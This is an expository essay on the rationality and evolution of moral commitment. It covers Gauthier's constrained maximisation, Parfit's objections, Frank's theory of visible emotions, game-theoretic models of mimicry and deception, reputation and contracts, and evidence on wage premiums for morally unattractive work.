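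A physical device can bind an agent to a commitment. *Commitment* (Skyrms, Adler and Rips, 2008) uses the example of the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy all human life if an enemy attacks or anyone tampers with it. Its builders included the second trigger because they would want to switch the machine off after an attack, and an enemy who knew they could do so would have nothing to fear. The enemy must also know that the machine exists, which its owners in the film neglected to ensure. Gauthier's agents have no such machine, so something else has to keep them from changing their minds.

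A further difficulty is that two constrained maximisers can see each other's dispositions and still not know whether they will cooperate. Each cooperates if she expects the other to, but what the other does depends in turn on what he expects of her. Both cooperating would fit their dispositions, but so would both defecting. Researchers have since studied this circularity with computer programs that read each other's code.

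A defender of Gauthier can accept that he changed the game and reply that people rarely play the bare prisoner's dilemma. They meet and talk beforehand, form impressions of each other, and have characters that they cannot change quickly. That is a reasonable answer about people, but it gives up part of what Gauthier wanted, which was for a person to keep her word because she sees good reason to. If she keeps it only because she cannot change, that explains what she does but doesn't show that it is rational.

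### Whether the act is rational too

Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but denied that acting on it must then be rational. Parfit (2001) supports this in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with an example adapted from Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, since the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

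Taking the drug was rational. On Gauthier's view, burning the manuscripts was also rational, because it resulted from a disposition that was good to have. Gauthier replied that the crazy acts help the man, since they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts now do only harm, yet they still come from an advantageous disposition. Parfit found it very hard to believe that they are rational.

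His other example forced Gauthier to revise his view. Two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up if he does not get it. Gauthier originally held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one had good reason to acquire it. On that view the second should keep the coconut and die, and Gauthier accepted this conclusion in 1986.

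Gauthier later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. The threat-ignorer can now hand over the coconut, because his disposition has turned out to be disastrous. But Parfit altered this case as well. Suppose ignoring threats saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better on the whole, so Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should refuse and die minutes before his rescue.

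Gauthier could avoid this by holding that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for the agent. Parfit argued that Gauthier would then have to give up his conclusion about promises. Being trustworthy benefits the manager of the distant office while the owner is deciding whether to hire him. Once he has the job and can steal secretly and quickly, he would do better without it, if only for as long as the theft takes. Gauthier could reply that no theft is ever safe enough, but that is the old claim that honesty is the best policy, and his argument was supposed to cover cases where dishonesty would benefit the agent.

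Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view of rationality will do better than people who accept the standard one, on which a rational act is the one with the best expected result. Parfit replied that on the standard view, it is also rational to acquire useful dispositions, if one can. The two views differ only on whether the resulting acts are rational. And even if believing Gauthier's view did make people better off, that would not make it true. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that those beliefs could still be false.

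The toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, raises a different problem. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she qualifies, she will receive the money in the morning and need not drink the toxin to keep it. She may not use hypnosis or make a side bet that would give her another reason to drink.

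In Kavka's toxin puzzle, an agent is offered money if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. By the afternoon she will have been paid or not, and drinking can only make her ill. She knows this at midnight, and Kavka concluded that she cannot intend to do something she knows she will have no reason to do, however much the intention is worth. Parfit's man could acquire his disposition by taking a drug, but Gauthier's agent has to acquire hers by reasoning, and she may be unable to do so unless she already believes that acting on it will be rational. The puzzle does not threaten Frank's theory in the same way, because the people in it get their consciences from evolution or upbringing.

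A partner needs to know whether an agent's honesty will last, not whether it is rational. If a manager cannot change his honest disposition, the owner can hire him without settling the dispute between Parfit and Gauthier. But if the manager can revise his dispositions and comes to agree with Parfit, he has no reason to remain honest once he is in the office, and an owner who can foresee this will not open the office.

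### Plans and resolute choice

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier stopped judging an act by the disposition behind it and judged it as part of a plan. He proposed that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves the agent better off than she would have been had she never adopted it. The manager who promised to be honest earns €1,000 a week by keeping his promise and would earn €500 had he never made it, so he should keep it. Someone whose threat has failed has no reason to carry it out, because doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. The woman in the toxin puzzle should drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

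This removes the most awkward result of the 1986 view, which treated promises and threats alike, but it does not answer Parfit's basic question. When the manager decides whether to steal, his options are €1,000 and €1,500. The €500 job is no longer an option, and Gauthier still has to explain why a comparison with it should count.

Edward McClennen had given an explanation of this kind in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He compared a sophisticated chooser with a resolute one. The sophisticated chooser adopts only plans she expects to want to carry out when the time comes. She knows that she would steal, so she either loses the job or pays for something that will hold her to her promise, such as the hostages in Raub's model. The resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, so she gets the job without paying for a hostage. McClennen argued that there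 is little reason to consider a way of choosing the rational one if it repeatedly leaves a person worse off by her own standards.

The argument is strongest where a person has only herself to deal with, since with a partner, her resolution brings no benefit unless he can see it. Parfit would also reject the inference that resolution is rational because it is beneficial. Gauthier had similarly complained that, on the standard view, being rational could be a curse. Parfit answered that people can be rewarded for irrational reasoning as well as irrational action, and that someone paid to reason badly is still reasoning badly.

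In the 1990s Gauthier also stopped claiming that people are too translucent to get away with deception. He suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh what one loses by keeping promises that one could have broken safely. Parfit asked what those benefits could be if an insincere promise would work just as well. Peace of mind is one, but Parfit thought it too small to support the whole argument.

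In *Twenty-Five On* (2013), Gauthier set constrained maximisation aside. He now held that rational people who interact should aim from the start at a fair outcome that cannot be improved for one person without making it worse for another, provided they expect others to do the same. Gauthier no longer has to explain why a maximiser would restrain himself, because he holds that rational people who can cooperate are not maximisers. Hobbes's Foole, however, is a maximiser, and this account gives him no reason he would recognise to change. It also gives up the ambition that made the 1986 argument so striking, which was to start from self-interest alone.

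### Whether Frank inherits the problem

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, argue that Frank's theory depends on a version of constrained maximisation, especially after his later revisions. They endorse Binmore's criticism and conclude that no consistent mathematics can describe a game in which constrained maximisation is possible. If they are right, even perfectly visible emotions cannot make cooperation rational in a prisoner's dilemma.

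The charge depends on what a disposition is. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* distinguishes between two possibilities. A disposition might be a psychological mechanism that makes a person cooperate against her preferences, in which case it causes her act without justifying it. Or it might be a change in her preferences, in which case she now most wants to cooperate, and doing so is rational in the ordinary sense. Frank's manager with a conscience fits the second description because he values a clear conscience more than the money he could steal, and game theory can easily account for his choice.

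For two people like him, the dilemma disappears. If guilt takes 3 from the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner, that payoff falls from 6 to 3, below the 4 from mutual cooperation. Each player then does best by matching the other's choice. Economists call this an assurance game. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and each player will cooperate if assured that the other will.

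Ross and Dumouchel believe that emotions can provide this assurance, so they keep much of Frank's theory. They accept that emotions can commit people in assurance games, though not in prisoner's dilemmas. But they reject his picture of an emotion as an inner state that shows on the face. They think emotions are social signals whose meaning comes from cultural conventions, and that people use these signals to settle which game they are playing before they play it. *Emotions, Signalling and Strategic Coordination*, a 2001 conference paper, makes the related proposal that emotional displays show others how strongly a person wants something in a bargain.

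Some of the disagreement with Frank comes from counting payoffs differently. In his 1987 model, payoffs are material, and they determine which type becomes more common. The same interaction can be a prisoner's dilemma if only money counts and an assurance game if everything the two people care about counts. Frank also doesn't need to show that people rationally choose to have a conscience or that each honest act is rational. To that extent, Binmore's objection that the power to bind oneself is unexplained is a bigger problem for Gauthier than for Frank. Binmore's objection about transparency applies to both, because someone who feels no guilt is still in a prisoner's dilemma and has a strong reason to pretend to feel it.

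Frank replied in the same issue of *Rationality and Society* with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*, and Ross and Dumouchel's rejoinder, *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (2004), followed directly after it. Their disagreement has practical consequences. A stranger has some chance of detecting sincerity at a first meeting if it is a state that shows in a person's face and voice. But if sincerity is only consistency between what a person signals and what she does, nobody can observe it until she has acted several times, and by then she has a reputation.

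## The case that mimics destroy the advantage

The most serious objection to Frank's argument is that someone who feels no guilt has good reason to fake it. A mimic who copies the outward signs of a principled agent gets the same offers as she does, but earns 6 where she earns 4. If the type that earns more becomes more common, mimics multiply until the signs no longer show who is principled. Partners then stop relying on the signs, and the principled agent is no better off than if her conscience were invisible.

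A sign of honesty that is hard to fake today may be easy to fake later. As Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) point out in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, if a signal is harder for defectors to send than for cooperators, any mutation that lets a defector send it as easily as a cooperator will eventually spread.

### How much deterrence is enough

The payoffs in the running example give a rough estimate of how large an obstacle would keep mimics from spreading. The thresholds below come from simple arithmetic on those payoffs, not from a published model. Suppose that nearly everyone is principled and that people accept any partner who shows the right signs.

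Let *F* be how much more a mimic loses by showing the signs than a principled agent does. The mimic earns 6 − *F* and the principled agent earns 4, so the mimic has no advantage if *F* is at least 2, which is T − R. An equal loss for both doesn't change the gap between them. If each loses 1, for example, the mimic earns 5 and the principled agent earns 3.

The risk of exposure can also remove the mimic's advantage. Suppose that partners detect him with probability *e* and then refuse to deal with him, which leaves him with 2. His average is then 6 − 4*e*, which is no more than 4 if *e* is at least ½. In general, the threshold for *e* is (T − R)/(T − P). The two obstacles add up, so a mimic has no advantage if *F* + 4*e* is at least 2.

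| Chance that a partner exposes the mimic | Extra cost of faking that removes his advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0 |

Exposing half of all mimics is a demanding standard, and the required share rises with the temptation, so a sign that is reliable enough for small bargains can fail in large ones. The manager of the distant office could earn €500 elsewhere, €1,000 by honest work and €1,500 by stealing, so the threshold is one half for him too. If he could take home €10,500 by stealing, the owner would have to expose 95 per cent of dishonest candidates.

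These thresholds determine which type spreads, not whether opportunists try to fake. An opportunist who cannot acquire a conscience compares 6 − *F*, his payoff if faking works, with the 2 he gets when everyone knows what he is. He gains from successful faking if *F* is below 4, and if *F* is zero he gains by trying even when faking rarely works. So principled agents can do better on average and still meet many mimics.

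### Letting preferences evolve

Economists have studied the problem with a method that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992 and Güth later named the indirect evolutionary approach. In ordinary evolutionary game theory, selection acts directly on behaviour, so a way of playing spreads if it earns more, whereas in the indirect approach selection acts on preferences. People's preferences differ and need not match their material payoffs. When two people meet, each chooses what best suits her own preferences, given what she expects the other to do. Their choices produce material payoffs, which alone determine which preferences become more common, either through inheritance or because people imitate those who do well. A population is stable if no small group of newcomers with other preferences can earn more than the residents.

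In the assurance game described earlier, some agents prefer mutual cooperation because guilt takes 3 from the payoff for cheating a cooperator. If everyone can see each other's preferences, two such agents can cooperate and earn 4 each, while against an opportunist they defect and earn 2. When they make up a share *h* of the population, they average 2 + 2*h* and opportunists average 2, so guilt spreads. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, note that altruism, spite and reciprocity usually succeed in these models for the same reason, since each commits its owner to behaviour that leads others to treat her better.

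If nobody can see preferences, the advantage disappears. An agent with this guilt will cooperate with a stranger only if the stranger is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. When guilty agents make up more than two thirds of the population, they can cooperate with everyone, but then opportunists earn 2 more than they do, as in Frank's model with invisible types, and the guilty agents' share falls. Below two thirds, guilty agents defect like everyone else, and both types earn 2, so guilt neither raises nor lowers an agent's payoff. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, call cooperative preferences in this state "dormant".

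This example illustrates a common result, which Ao and Wu attribute to Güth and Hartmut Kliemt (1998), among others. When people meet at random and cannot observe one another's preferences, those who care only about material payoffs do at least as well on average as everyone else, so selection weakly favours them.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) treats the question more generally. In its model, randomly paired people play a two-person game and see their partners' preferences always, never or some of the time. If preferences are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn the players more if both used it. If preferences are never visible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only his own choice. Every strict equilibrium, in which such a change would leave him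 worse off, is then stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation can be stable when preferences are visible, but mutual defection is stable when they are hidden.

Suppose that visibility is partial. Everyone defects except a few newcomers, who recognise one another with probability *p* and cooperate with anyone they recognise, even without knowing whether the recognition is mutual. In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 and raises her partner's by 4, so two newcomers average 2 + 2*p* with each other. They earn 2 against residents, so they do slightly better than the residents even if *p* is only 0.01. Dekel and colleagues found that strict equilibria can lose their stability in this way however rarely people recognise each other, as long as the signal, when it appears, reveals the other player's preferences with certainty. Pardo (2017), in *A note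 on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable no matter how often people receive it.

An occasional unmistakable sign therefore helps cooperators establish themselves more than constant vague impressions do, but it is also the sign that opportunists would most like to copy.

### Secret handshakes and forged ones

In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described the "secret handshake", which could let a few cooperators take over a population stuck in a bad outcome. The newcomers exchange a message that residents do not notice or cannot profit from noticing. They cooperate with anyone who returns the message and treat residents as residents treat one another. If mutual defection earns each player 2 and mutual cooperation earns each 4, newcomers who make up 5 per cent of a population of defectors average 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 4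 = 2.10. The residents earn 2, so the newcomers spread.

But another newcomer can give the handshake and then cheat. In the same population, he averages 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.20, so from the start he does better than newcomers who give the handshake and cooperate. Eventually everyone gives the handshake and defects, and cooperation can return only with a new handshake. There may not be one available. Heller and Mohlin credit Karl Wärneryd and Karl Schlag with pointing out that if the residents already use every possible message, newcomers have no way to recognise each other.

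A handshake is safer in an assurance game, where each player only needs to know that the other will cooperate. It can therefore help people with a conscience find one another, but it cannot keep opportunists out.

Robson and Larry Samuelson (2011) extended the criticism to bodily signs of emotion. Signs such as tightened lips or a flash of the eyes evolved, and so did their link to the feelings behind them. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", they wrote, since both animals and people offer ample evidence of it. In Ao and Wu's summary of the argument, a successful signal attracts mimics, the mimics make it uninformative, and the result may be an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics. In such a cycle principled agents would neither take over nor die out, and how common they were would depend on how fast new signs arose and how fast opportunists learned to copy them.

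Frank's model rules this process out, because no opportunist in it can produce the most honest-looking signals. Joseph Harrington published a comment on the model in the *American Economic Review* in 1989, and Frank replied the same year.

A small change to the model shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that one opportunist in ten looks exactly like a principled agent. Someone with the most honest face possible is then principled with probability

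*h* / [*h* + 0.1 × (1 − *h*)],

which is less than ½ whenever *h* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Below that share, it does not pay to trust anybody, and both types earn 2. In Frank's version a small group of principled agents could always grow, but here it cannot get started. Above that share, the perfect mimics earn more than anyone else, so they would not remain one opportunist in ten for long.

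### When deception is a skill that evolves

Robson and Samuelson wanted models in which preferences, signals and responses to signals all evolve together. Heller and Mohlin took a step in that direction by letting preferences evolve along with the ability to deceive. Each person in their model has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. A higher level takes more resources, either because a larger brain uses more energy or because learning to deceive leaves less time to learn other things.

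When two people differ in sophistication, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If he succeeds, he sees her preferences perfectly and can make her believe anything he likes about what he intends to do. If he fails, or if they are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences and plays accordingly.

In Heller and Mohlin's model, whether cooperation survives depends on the effective cost of deception. They calculate this by dividing the cost of each cognitive level by the probability that an agent at that level deceives someone at the lowest level, then taking the smallest ratio. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is stable if the gain from defecting against a cooperator (T − R) is no greater than the effective cost. Otherwise no stable population exists.

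Suppose the cheapest way to deceive people costs 0.5 and works 20 per cent of the time. The effective cost is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so mutual cooperation is stable. If the success rate rises to 30 per cent, the effective cost falls to about 1.7, and mutual cooperation is no longer stable.

When cooperation is stable, everyone cooperates, unlike in Frank's mixed population. Everyone also has the lowest level of sophistication, because being good at deception or detection gains people nothing when they all behave alike. There are no successful deceivers, because becoming one would leave a person worse off.

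This condition is stricter than the exposure threshold calculated earlier. The deceiver in this model knows whether he has succeeded, and when he fails he can cooperate and still earn 4. If partners see through him nine times in ten, he still gains an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so only a cost of at least 0.2 will deter him. Exposing half of all mimics is enough if exposure loses them the deal, but not if they can tell they have been seen through and then cooperate.

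The favourable result also depends on people reading one another perfectly whenever nobody is deceiving them. In an extension, Heller and Mohlin instead assume that each person sees the other's preferences with a probability below 1 and otherwise learns nothing. No population playing the prisoner's dilemma is then stable, even if deceivers would always lose more than they gain.

Cooperation may break down among the guilty agents described earlier, because they cooperate with any partner who is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. They would therefore cooperate with a newcomer who cheats one time in three, and he would average about 4.7, while they get 4 from one another. They could stop him by cooperating only when they were certain of their partner, but then they could not cooperate with anyone they had failed to read.

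Cooperation may persist even without a stable population. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that when deception takes little effort, a population might cycle forever between periods when almost everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when people differ in sophistication and cooperate less.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that some signs burden opportunists more than principled agents. This resembles the handicap principle in biology, which holds that a signal is reliable if it burdens the sender in a way that makes faking it not worthwhile. Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen qualified the principle in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993), arguing that stable signals need to be honest only "on average" and that perfect honesty will almost never occur. This fits Frank's argument, which requires only that principled agents look somewhat more honest than opportunists.

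But the difference in cost must still be at least 2 in every deal if partners never expose mimics. An opportunist may need to learn to seem sincere only once. If learning costs him 50 and he uses the skill in 100 deals, it costs him 0.5 per deal, which is too little to remove his advantage. The difference must also be material. A principled agent may enjoy a generous act that an opportunist resents, but if they spend the same amount on it, the opportunist still comes out 2 ahead when he cheats.

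People might also get better at detecting mimics as mimics get better at deceiving them. Manson and colleagues describe theoretical work in which a continuing arms race between deceptive signallers and sceptical receivers leads to frequent cooperation and rare exploitation. Without the arms race, guilt and accurate prediction could not keep out people who always defect. This defence therefore requires people to keep getting better at detection rather than rely on a fixed ability to read faces.

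Vigilance uses up some of the gain from cooperation, however. In another extension, Heller and Mohlin let people's preferences depend on their partner's type. A whole population can then remain sophisticated enough to resist deception, provided that deceiving them uses up enough of the deceiver's payoff and that staying sophisticated uses up less of their own than they gain from cooperating. In the running example, mutual cooperation gives each person 2 more than mutual defection. If everyone gives up 1.5 to stay vigilant, they can continue to cooperate, but each is left with 2.5, only 0.5 more than if they all defected and gave up nothing for vigilance.

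Another defence treats good conduct itself as the signal. In a 2014 model by the economist Ed Hopkins, which Ao and Wu discuss, altruistic behaviour requires sacrifice and attracts better partners. This partly solves the problem of mimics, because they have to be generous to copy generosity. Whether a mimic loses overall depends on what he can do afterwards.

In a simple example that is not Hopkins's own, a candidate must first give up 4 to do a good turn. He then gets up to five deals with a principled partner. If he cheats, the partner leaves and he earns 2 from each remaining deal.

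| Type of candidate | Total after five deals |
|---|---|
| Opportunist who does not do the good turn | 10 |
| Mimic who cheats in the first deal | 10 |
| Principled agent | 16 |
| Mimic who cheats only in the last deal | 18 |

The good turn makes early cheating pointless, but a patient mimic still finishes 2 ahead of the principled agent. The mimic's partner gets four honest deals, which is better than being cheated in the first one.

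Partner choice can protect principled agents even when nobody can read character, as long as it brings similar people together. Suppose each person meets someone of her own type with probability *a* and otherwise a random member of the population. Principled agents who always cooperate then earn 4*a* − 2 more than opportunists, so they do better whenever *a* is above ½, however rare they are. Heller and Mohlin pair people at random to keep this effect out of their results. Ao and Wu cite recent work on screening institutions, which get people to sort themselves by offering arrangements that appeal to different types.

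Such sorting does not solve the original problem if it depends on a sign that mimics can copy, because a community that admits anyone who seems honest will admit mimics too. The freedom to refuse a partner is less powerful than sorting, because it protects a principled agent only from people she distrusts, and she may trust a mimic. In Ao and Wu's own model, in which people deal with one another through AI agents, refusal stops selection against cooperators in some equilibria but not others.

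### When principled agents survive

In all of these models, principled agents lose their advantage if partners meet at random and cannot tell them from opportunists. Opportunists replace them if they go on trusting strangers, and if they stop, they survive but their consciences never affect what they do.

Visibly ethical agents keep their advantage if mimics lose at least as much as they gain by cheating. The loss might come from the effort of faking, from missed deals after exposure, or from the difficulty of finding honest partners once honest people deal mostly with each other. This obstacle must also last. Frank's case is strongest if, as Koliofotis argues, the same emotion produces both the honest act and its visible sign. If people can learn the sign separately, his case is at its weakest, because those who learn to fake it also receive the rewards for honesty.

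Models differ on whether a few cheats will always remain. In Frank's model, a small rise in the number of cheats soon reverses itself. Carmichael (1995), in *Cheaters never prosper, sometimes*, notes that many other attractive evolutionary models have no stable state with a small proportion of cheats. He was questioning whether sociopathy has an evolutionary origin, and concluded that nobody could tell without definitive evidence about early human society. Frank's argument faces the same difficulty. Most people today know both honest people and cheats, but a society in Frank's stable mixture could look the same at any given moment as one partway through a cycle of signs and forgeries.

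## The view that reputation and contracts are enough, and the case of firms

People may behave honestly without a conscience. Most managers want to keep their jobs, most shopkeepers want their customers to come back, and anyone who breaks a written contract risks a lawsuit. An opportunist in these positions has reason to behave well, and his partners can rely on him without knowing his character. If such incentives cover nearly every bargain that matters, a visible conscience brings little advantage, whether or not opportunists can fake one.

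### When opportunists keep their word

Suppose that two opportunists play the prisoner's dilemma of the running example, and that after each round there is a probability *d* that they will play another. Each cooperates until the other cheats, and from then on defects for good. If neither cheats, each earns 4 a round for an average of 1/(1 − *d*) rounds. A player who cheats at once earns 6 in that round and 2 in every later one. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

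4/(1 − *d*) ≥ 6 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.5. In general, *d* must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio as the share of mimics that partners had to expose.

| Chance of another round (*d*) | Total from cooperating | Total from cheating at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 24 |

When *d* is above one half, two people with no scruples can cooperate indefinitely. But they may not, because if each expects the other to defect from the start, defecting is the best reply at any value of *d*.

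Reputation can support cooperation even between people who will never meet again, if others learn how they behaved. A restaurant near a railway station may never serve the same tourist twice, but the next tourist has read the reviews. Third-party ratings therefore turn a series of single encounters into something close to a repeated game.

A guarantee can work even when the seller has no future business to protect. Suppose a manufacturer saves €20 a machine by using cheap parts, and that 30 per cent of the cheap machines break within a year, compared with 2 per cent of the good ones. If he promises €100 for every breakdown, he can expect to pay €30 for each cheap machine and €2 for each good one. The €28 difference is more than the €20 he saves, so he builds good machines. A customer who sees the guarantee can work this out without knowing anything about the manufacturer's character. A bond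 that he forfeits for bad work has the same effect, as do the hostages in Raub's model.

But somebody has to notice the cheating. Suppose it is detected with probability *q*, and otherwise the partner carries on as before. Cheating once gains 2 today and, with probability *q*, loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation then requires *d*, the chance of another round, to be at least 1/(1 + *q*). That threshold is 0.67 if half of all cheating is detected, 0.91 if a tenth is, and 0.99 if a hundredth is.

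### Where records and contracts fall short

Frank's reply starts from cheating that nobody would discover. Frank and Pettit (2018), in *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, describe a man who spends 45 minutes in traffic taking leftover pesticide to an approved disposal site. He could pour it down his basement drain at midnight, and the government would have no practical way of knowing. Some people would do so once they realised this, but many would be offended by the suggestion.

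Contracts have a different kind of gap, because nobody can anticipate everything that might happen. The owner of the distant office can specify the manager's hours and how he keeps the accounts, but not how he should treat a customer in a situation neither of them has imagined.

One of the two authors had an experience of this sort with a builder. In April they agreed on the price of a house without putting it in writing. In May the builder sold identical houses nearby for much more and proposed raising the price. When the buyer reminded him of their agreement, the builder replied that he had always boasted of never going back on a handshake, and he kept to the April price. The boast makes the story ambiguous, since a man who advertises his handshake has a reputation to protect. Frank and Pettit would answer that wanting a reputation for keeping promises means wanting the business it brings,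 while wanting esteem means wanting to be thought of as someone who keeps promises, including by oneself. Someone who wants esteem therefore has his own good opinion at stake even when nobody else is watching.

Frank and Pettit expect that people who could do wrong unseen for long enough would gradually lose their virtue. If so, a conscience can survive a temporary lack of supervision, but perhaps not a permanent one.

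Frank also argued that a good record is evidence of character, even though opportunists have reason to build one, because immediate gains tempt some of them to cheat anyway. With a 60 per cent chance of another round, cooperating is worth 10 in total and cheating 9, so a patient opportunist cooperates. For an opportunist who counts everything after today at half its value, cooperating is worth 7 and cheating 7.5, so he cheats, against his own long-run interest. A clean record therefore suggests that something other than calculation kept the person honest.

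A clean record is stronger evidence of principle when opportunists slip more often. Suppose half of all candidates are principled, and each opportunist has a 20 per cent chance every year of giving in and getting caught. After five years, about a third of the opportunists still have clean records, so the probability that a candidate with a clean record is principled is 0.75. After ten years it is 0.90. But this reasoning fails for opportunists patient enough never to cheat where they might be caught, and they are the people to fear when cheating would leave no trace.

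Reputation can itself depend on other people's consciences. If two players know which round will be the last, and each knows the other to be an opportunist, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* (Albuquerque and Cabral, 2021) discusses a well-known exception that David Kreps and three colleagues published in 1982. If a player is unsure whether her partner is an opportunist or a "crazy" type with other motives, an opportunist may gain by acting like the crazy type, but only because she thinks that type might exist.

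### Whether responsible firms can survive

Firms are a hard test of Frank's argument. They face competitors who will undercut them, they have lawyers to write their contracts, and they cannot signal honesty by blushing, as a person can. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens* (Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor, 2008) defines corporate social responsibility as sacrificing profits in the social interest. The economist Milton Friedman famously argued in 1970 that a manager who does this, for instance by cutting emissions further than the law requires, is spending the shareholders' money. The manager's firm will also have higher costs than a rival that does only what the law requires.

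Frank answered in a 1996 chapter, *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?* He accepted that responsible firms have higher costs but argued that they can recover them by solving commitment problems that opportunistic rivals cannot. An employee may work for modest pay now in return for a legally unenforceable promise of better treatment later. A customer may pay more for quality that she cannot check before buying. A supplier may install equipment useful to only one client, who could then demand a lower price. In each case the weaker side has to act first and will do so only with a firm it trusts.

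The running example shows how much extra cost such a firm could bear. Suppose it earns 4 from each partner who can tell that it is principled and cooperates with it, and 2 from each of the others. An opportunistic rival that nobody trusts earns 2 from everyone. If a share *s* of partners recognise and cooperate with the responsible firm, it does better than the rival as long as its extra cost per deal is below 2*s*. That limit is 1 if half its partners can recognise it, and zero if none can.

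Frank added that many people prefer to deal with responsible firms, even when they know that their own purchases are too small to change anything. This preference gives those firms a source of income separate from trust. A customer who buys from a clean manufacturer because she cares about rivers need not trust it any more than its rivals on price or quality.

Writing with Pettit two decades later, Frank was less hopeful about customers. Buyers can see or infer a product's price and quality, but they usually cannot see whether its maker pays its full taxes, protects its staff, admits hidden risks or stays out of back-room lobbying. Competition therefore gives firms little reason to do these things. Employees and suppliers see more of a firm's behavior, and most of the useful evidence comes from employees.

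### What people charge for work they think wrong

In the same year, Frank, in *What price the moral high ground?*, looked for evidence of moral preferences in wages. If two jobs differ only in how much good they do, and people care about doing good, then at equal pay the job that does more good will attract too many applicants and the other too few. The employer offering the job that does less good must therefore pay more, and the difference in pay measures how much workers care.

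Frank began with indirect evidence. In a national survey of American college students, 43 per cent rated the chance to help others as highly important in an ideal job, and only 13 per cent gave it little or no importance. In a study of business executives, one at a retail firm known for fair dealing said the firm hired from the same pool as other shops but got more courteous staff and "probably" paid a little less. An executive in the electrical industry, which had been through a price-fixing scandal, said students now questioned recruiters about collusion.

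His own evidence was more direct. Cornell undergraduates said they would write advertisements for the American Cancer Society for about half the pay they would want to advertise Camel cigarettes. In a large sample of graduates, even crude measures of a job's moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in pay than education, experience and the other usual variables did. Women chose morally satisfying jobs more often than men did, but the men who chose them gave up just as much pay.

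The students' choice was hypothetical, and the graduates' jobs differed in many ways besides their morality. Later research had the same difficulty. *The Price of Morals* (Benedict, McClough and McClough, 2006) combined a 1998 salary survey of American business economists with students' ratings of how morally satisfying different sectors were. Economists in for-profit firms earned almost 150 per cent more than those in non-profit organisations, after adjustments for qualifications and for the kind of person who chooses each sector. A gap that large probably has other causes besides the moral appeal of the work.

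Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, used wage records and an experiment. They asked people in Switzerland to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with official wage data. Hourly wages were 7 to 15 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality, depending on which industries they included and who did the rating. They controlled for workers' age, experience and other characteristics, but tobacco wholesalers and lenders may differ from other employers in ways the data do not record.

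The experiment removes that doubt by changing only the morality of the job. Groups of six participants competed over 15 rounds for work advising a client, who would later act on the advice. In some groups the job was to recommend a good option. In others it was to dishonestly recommend the one option that paid the client nothing and reduced a donation for treating children with malaria. Both jobs took the same effort, yet wages for the dishonest one were persistently higher. Participants who had been most willing to lie for money at others' expense in an earlier task were hired more often, but only for the dishonest job.

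This sorting matters more for Frank's argument than the wage gap does. A firm that people consider unethical pays more for its staff and also tends to get those who mind cheating least, so customers have some reason to think worse of it. A second experiment complicates this prediction. It also included a job that did good, and employees could give up some pay to reduce the harm or increase the benefit of their work. Those in the harmful job did so more often than those in the good job.

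The newest study, which also covers the most workers, is Krueger, Metzger and Wu's *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (2026). They asked 300 people to rate the environmental sustainability of 95 sectors and linked the ratings to records of Sweden's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. Their main analysis is limited to men, because military enlistment tests had measured men's cognitive and social skills. Men in the most sustainable fifth of sectors earned about 8 per cent less than similar men in the same occupation in other sectors.

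| Comparison in the Swedish data | Pay gap |
|---|---|
| Similar workers in the same occupation, across all sectors | about 8% |
| The same, for occupations found in almost every sector | about 13% |
| The same worker in a sustainable and an unsustainable sector | about 5% |
| Firms with the best environmental ratings and others in their industry | about 4% |

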